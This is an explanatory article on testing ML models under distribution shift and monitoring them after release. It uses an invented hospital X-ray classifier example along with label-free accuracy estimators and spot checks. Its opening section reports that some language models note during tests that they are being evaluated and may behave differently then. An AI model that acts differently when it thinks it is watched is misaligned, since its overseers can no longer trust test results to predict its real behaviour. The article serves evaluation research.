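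Real conversations are a better source of test queries. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next response. They compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these responses with the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, the worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how software tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

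That is fairly good evidence that the conversations didn't change much between two successive releases, at least for these behaviours. It doesn't cover a sudden change or a new product, and the data excluded business customers and coding tools. Direct counting also can't reliably measure the rates of very rare behaviours, so a developer could use recent conversations as the test queries and extrapolate from their tail to a larger number of queries.

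Test and use can also differ because some models write during a test that it looks like an evaluation, and they may behave differently when they do. Suppose a model writes this in 90% of its test answers and never in use, and none of those answers is harmful. Every measured p is then a tenth of the real one, and adding test queries doesn't correct it. A recent example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers to approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Testers can reduce the difference by using real conversations. Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's models showed awareness of being tested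 about as often in simulated deployments as in actual use, and much less often than in traditional tests.

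## Running the tests in order and checking the model after release

Listing the possible shifts comes first because the list determines what the other tests have to cover. The results of those tests then determine where the operator may use the model. Before testing, the operator should write down the highest error rate it will accept. If it sets the limit afterwards, it will be tempted to choose one that the model meets.

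According to the National Academies, research papers, standards and engineering practice offer little on how to evaluate machine-learning systems during deployment and operation. The rules in this table are therefore a proposal:

| Step | Restrict the release if | Stop the release if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the possible shifts | No data cover a listed change, but the operator can exclude it | Such a change is likely and the operator can neither exclude nor detect it |
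| 2. Compute worst cases | The error rate exceeds the limit for a mix of cases found at a few sites | It exceeds the limit for a mix that most sites could have |
| 3. Leave out environments | One environment fails for a known reason | An environment fails and nobody can explain why |
| 4. Withhold extremes | The error rate passes the limit some way beyond the training range | It passes the limit at the edge, and the operator cannot keep such cases out |
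| 5. Set limits on use | Staff have to enforce some limits by hand | Nobody can enforce them |
| 6. Release | A new site has not passed its own labelled check | Nobody has the authority to withdraw the model |
| 7. Monitor | A labelled check raises an alarm at one site (pause the model there) | Several sites raise alarms (withdraw it everywhere) |

An error rate meets the limit only if the upper end of its confidence interval does. Suppose the limit is 15% and the measured rate is 13%. With 1,000 cases, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 14.7%, which meets the limit. With 250 cases it is 16.5%, so the evaluator needs more labels.

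### A hospital group tests a classifier

The following example is invented, including all its numbers. A hospital group has a classifier that decides whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. The training data come from nine sites and cover patients aged 18 to 80, and all the scanners came from one manufacturer. The group plans to use the model at these nine sites and later at three others. On a random held-out set, the error rate is 10%. The group's doctors will accept at most 15% at any site and 20% in any age group. (A real operator would set separate limits for missed pneumonia and false alarms.)

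The group lists five possible changes: more older patients, new sites, patients over 80, children, and scanners from another manufacturer. It can test the first three with its existing data. Because it has no data on children or the other manufacturer's scanners, the model may not be used with either.

To find the worst case, the group splits the error rate by age. It is 16% for patients aged 60 or over, who make up 40% of cases, and 6% for younger patients. If these two rates stay the same and a share s of a site's patients is 60 or over, the site's error rate is 6 + 10s percent, which reaches the 15% limit at s = 0.9. One of the three later sites is a geriatric hospital where the share is 95%, so the group drops it from the plan.

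Leaving out one site at a time gives error rates between 8% and 13% at eight sites, but 27% at the ninth. At the other eight, staff use a portable scanner only for patients too ill to stand, and the scanner leaves a mark in the corner of the image. The model had learned to treat this mark as a sign of pneumonia. The ninth site uses portable scanners for every patient, so the model raises many false alarms there. The random held-out set hid the problem because the training data included the ninth site. MIT EECS describes a similar risk, in which a model links an irrelevant marking on one hospital's X-rays with a disease.

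Since the developers can explain the failure, they could release the model without the ninth site. Instead, they crop the corners of all images, retrain, and go back to step 2. The age results barely change, and the error rate at the ninth site falls to 12%. This score is no longer a clean test, because the developers used the site's data to find the fault. Each new site needs its own check, because even with nine clean scores, the chance that at least one of the two remaining new sites does worse than all nine would be about 2/11, or 18%.

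To estimate the error rate for patients over 80, the developers train a test model on patients aged up to 65 and a control model on the same number of patients of all ages. The test model's error rate is higher than the control's by 1 percentage point at ages 66 to 70, 5 points at 71 to 75 and 10 points at 76 to 80. The full model's error rate is 17% at ages 76 to 80. If its error rate rises beyond age 80 as the test model's did beyond 65, it will be about 18% at ages 81 to 85 and 22% at 86 to 90. The group sets the upper age limit at 85.

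The limits on use are then ages 18 to 85, sites where at most 90% of patients are 60 or over, and scanners from the original manufacturer. Software reads the age and manufacturer stored with each image and gives no result if either is outside the limits. At the two new sites, the model first runs with its output hidden from doctors while radiologists label 250 cases at each. The group releases the model at a site if it makes 28 errors or fewer there. If the model's true error rate at a site were 15%, it would pass this check about one time in 20. At a true rate of 10%, it would fail nearly one time in four, and the group would then need more labelled cases.

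### Estimating accuracy without labels

After release, new images arrive every day, but labelling them takes a radiologist's time, and the labels may come weeks later. Several methods estimate accuracy from the unlabelled images alone.

Garg and colleagues predict the error rate from the share of new cases where the model's confidence falls below a threshold. On most of their benchmarks, the estimate was off by less than 6 percentage points on average. When the new images showed subtypes missing from the training data for a class, it was off by 7 to 18 points.

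Because the share below the threshold equals the error rate on the old data, those data contain as many confident errors as unconfident correct predictions. The estimate is right on new data only if these two numbers are equal there too. Garg and colleagues prove that they stay equal in a simple model with one genuine and one spurious feature, if only the strength of the spurious correlation changes. The method can therefore work even when a model relies on a spurious feature. But if the genuine feature also loses its most clear-cut values, the method overestimates accuracy.

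Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compare several networks. Two networks agree on a case if they give the same prediction, right or wrong, so measuring agreement requires no labels. Baek and colleagues found that when accuracy is on the line, agreement between pairs of networks is too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. An evaluator can use this in three steps:

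1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on the old test data and on the new data.
2. Convert these shares with Φ⁻¹, as for accuracy on the line, and fit a straight line.
3. Apply the line to the model's known accuracy on the old data.

For example, if the slope is 0.9 and the intercept is −0.2, a model with 90% accuracy on the old data should have about 83% on the new data. A refined version also uses the model's agreement with each of the other networks. The table compares its average error, in percentage points, with that of the confidence threshold.

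| New data | R² of the agreement line | Error, agreement | Error, confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| New photos for ImageNet | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| New photos for CIFAR-10, a set of small images | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Tumour slides from other hospitals | 0.23 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Camera traps | 0.42 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

A poor fit is a sign that the estimate shouldn't be trusted, and the confidence threshold provides no such sign. A good fit is weaker evidence that the estimate is accurate, since the estimate for the small images was off by 3.9 points despite a nearly perfect line. The method requires at least three networks, but three networks give only three pairs, too few to judge the fit. Evaluators can use saved copies from a single training run to get enough networks, though the errors are slightly larger.

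Agreement can also stay high because all the networks make the same mistake, as Schott and colleagues' networks did with objects of unfamiliar size. Yu and colleagues describe later work that predicts agreement will not match accuracy when the balance of rare and common features changes.

Newer methods give a decision instead of an estimate. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) fits a logistic regression to labelled old cases. The regression uses twelve measures of the model's output, such as its highest confidence, to estimate the probability that a prediction is right. The filter compares the average probability on the new data with the average on the old. It assumes that accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin, and returns "suitable" only if the data give enough evidence against this, and "inconclusive" otherwise. A small sample is therefore less likely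 to pass than in an ordinary test, where it tends to pass because the test assumes that nothing has changed.

On satellite images, with a margin of zero, the filter never returned "suitable" in the 8,400 experiments where accuracy had fallen by at least 3 points, though it occasionally did after smaller falls. The full set of nearly 29,000 experiments reuses 46 groups of images and three trained models, so it is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent experiments would be. At a 5% significance level, the rate of wrong approvals on shifted data was 1.8% for satellite images and 3.1% for images of cells, although the confidence interval for the cells reaches about 12%.

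The filter's guarantee against wrong approvals holds only if the predicted probabilities are right on average for the new data, and nobody can check this without labels. The filter is also not designed for label shift, so it could miss the change in Tan and colleagues' example, where a clinic stops selecting patients who misuse drugs.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a monitor that uses disagreement between models to flag harmful shifts but not harmless ones. D3M has guarantees under certain assumptions, but its detection rate varied noticeably between runs.

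Garg and colleagues proved that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled images under every shift, because the same images can be consistent with very different accuracies. Unlabelled checks are still worth running every day, because they take almost no effort and can reveal some faults quickly, such as a failing detector that blurs the images and lowers the model's confidence. An operator should treat a warning as a reason to collect labels, but shouldn't assume the model still works just because no warning has appeared.

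### Labelled spot checks

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that clinical monitoring should consist of formal hypothesis tests. They describe two tests of a model's performance, one for whether it has fallen by more than a tolerable amount since release and one for whether it is now below a fixed minimum.

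A spot check applies this idea to a random sample of recent cases. If the old error rate p₀ is well known, the number of labelled cases needed to detect a rise to p₁ is approximately

n = [ (1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]².

The 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% level, which means that an unchanged model sets off the alarm 5% of the time. The 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, which means that a real rise to p₁ sets it off 80% of the time. For an old error rate of 10%:

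| New error rate | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|
| 12% | 1,470 |
| 15% | 250 |
| 20% | 70 |

Because errors come in whole numbers, a test on 250 cases can't have a false alarm rate of exactly 5% and a detection rate of exactly 80%. Setting the alarm at 33 errors gives a 6% chance of a false alarm and an 81% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate to 15%. Raising the threshold to 34 lowers these chances to 4% and 76%. If the old error rate comes from a small sample, the comparison requires about 540 cases from before the change and 540 from after it.

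The sample has to be random. A sample of cases that doctors complained about would overstate the error rate, and a sample of cases with quick diagnoses might understate it. The people who label the cases should not see the model's output, because it could influence their labels.

The operator should also check each site separately. Suppose the hospital group spreads 250 cases evenly over its nine original sites, and the error rate at one site doubles from 10% to 20%. The overall rate rises only to 11.1%, and an alarm set at 33 errors goes off 17% of the time. With 250 cases from the affected site alone, it goes off more than 99% of the time. Checking all nine sites this way requires 2,250 labels per round, and it can still miss a decline that affects only one group of patients within a site. Dolin and colleagues suggest testing whether the pattern of errors across patients has changed, which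 can reveal such a decline even when the average stays the same. They warn that testing many patient characteristics at once requires larger samples.

With nine sites each checked four times a year, an alarm set at 33 errors will go off falsely about twice a year. When an alarm goes off, the group can pause the model at that site and label a second batch of 250 before doing anything more drastic. If nothing has changed, the chance that both batches trigger the alarm is about 0.4%.

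### A new scanner at one site

In the fifth month after release, the fourth site in the invented hospital group replaces its scanner with a newer model from the same manufacturer. The new scanner automatically sharpens its images, which still pass the software's manufacturer check. No test before release could have measured the effect, because none of the nine sites had such a scanner.

On the sharpened images, the classifier misses faint signs of pneumonia and is confident that the lungs are clear. Its error rate doubles. Out of every 1,000 images:

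| | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Errors above the confidence threshold | 40 | 150 |
| Errors below the threshold | 60 | 50 |
| Correct predictions below the threshold | 40 | 40 |
| Predicted error rate | 10% | 9% |
| Actual error rate | 10% | 20% |

The confidence threshold therefore indicates a slight improvement. The group has also kept a dozen copies of the network from training, but these have the same fault, and their predictions match as often as before. The suitability filter estimates that accuracy has risen from 90% to 91% and returns "suitable".

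At the next quarterly spot check, radiologists find 51 errors in 250 images from the site. The group pauses the classifier there and confirms the problem with a second batch, which has 48 errors. If the site takes 100 images a day and installed the scanner 60 days earlier, the classifier has made about 600 extra errors since then. If the group had required a labelled check after every change of equipment, it could have collected 250 images in the first three days.

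The labels also allow the group to correct the filter. Pouget and colleagues propose replacing the margin m with

m′ = m + Δ_old − Δ_new,

where Δ is the estimated accuracy minus the true accuracy. Here Δ_old is 0 and Δ_new is about 91 − 80 = 11 points. If m is 5 points, m′ is −6, so the filter now requires an estimated accuracy of at least 96% and returns "inconclusive". The correction applies to this scanner and may be wrong for the next one.

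The developers add labelled images from the new scanner and retrain. Because retraining produces a different model, they start again at step 2, and in step 3 they now also leave out one type of scanner at a time. They could instead let the model update continuously as labels arrive. Dolin and colleagues warn that such updates can follow random fluctuations and reduce accuracy without anyone noticing, and that a constantly changing model is hard to audit.

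### What official bodies ask for

The National Academies' 2025 report is a research agenda that mostly identifies gaps. It calls for continuous evaluation during operation and separates three goals. Reliability means performing well under expected conditions, robustness means doing so under slightly different ones, and resilience means performing or recovering under unexpected ones. The report describes resilience as largely unaddressed. It also calls for test data that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. Developers would then have to keep the risk acceptable across a range of probabilities for these scenarios, which resembles steps 1 and 2. The report leaves open whether analysing the task can set an upper bound on the shift the system will encounter. Until someone answers that question, the list in step 1 depends on expert judgement.

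Dolin and colleagues note that medical software guidelines from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices in the United States, already emphasise statistically valid monitoring in real use. But a 2024 review they cite found plans for surveillance after release for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the agency.

In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices. Newberger (2025), in *Request for Comments*, reports that the agency wanted practical ways to manage performance drift, such as detecting changes in a device's inputs and outputs. In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists performance metrics, sources of data after release, and monitoring triggers and response protocols among the topics. A request for comments imposes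 no duties, so operators still choose their own alarm points and responses.

In August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper with questions about evaluating devices that use generative AI before release and monitoring them afterwards. The agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include guidance on AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that more than 1,600 authorised AI devices are available, but that regulators have no central way to track how they perform after deployment. The FDA has awarded a contract to build a system for this, according to Yesil.
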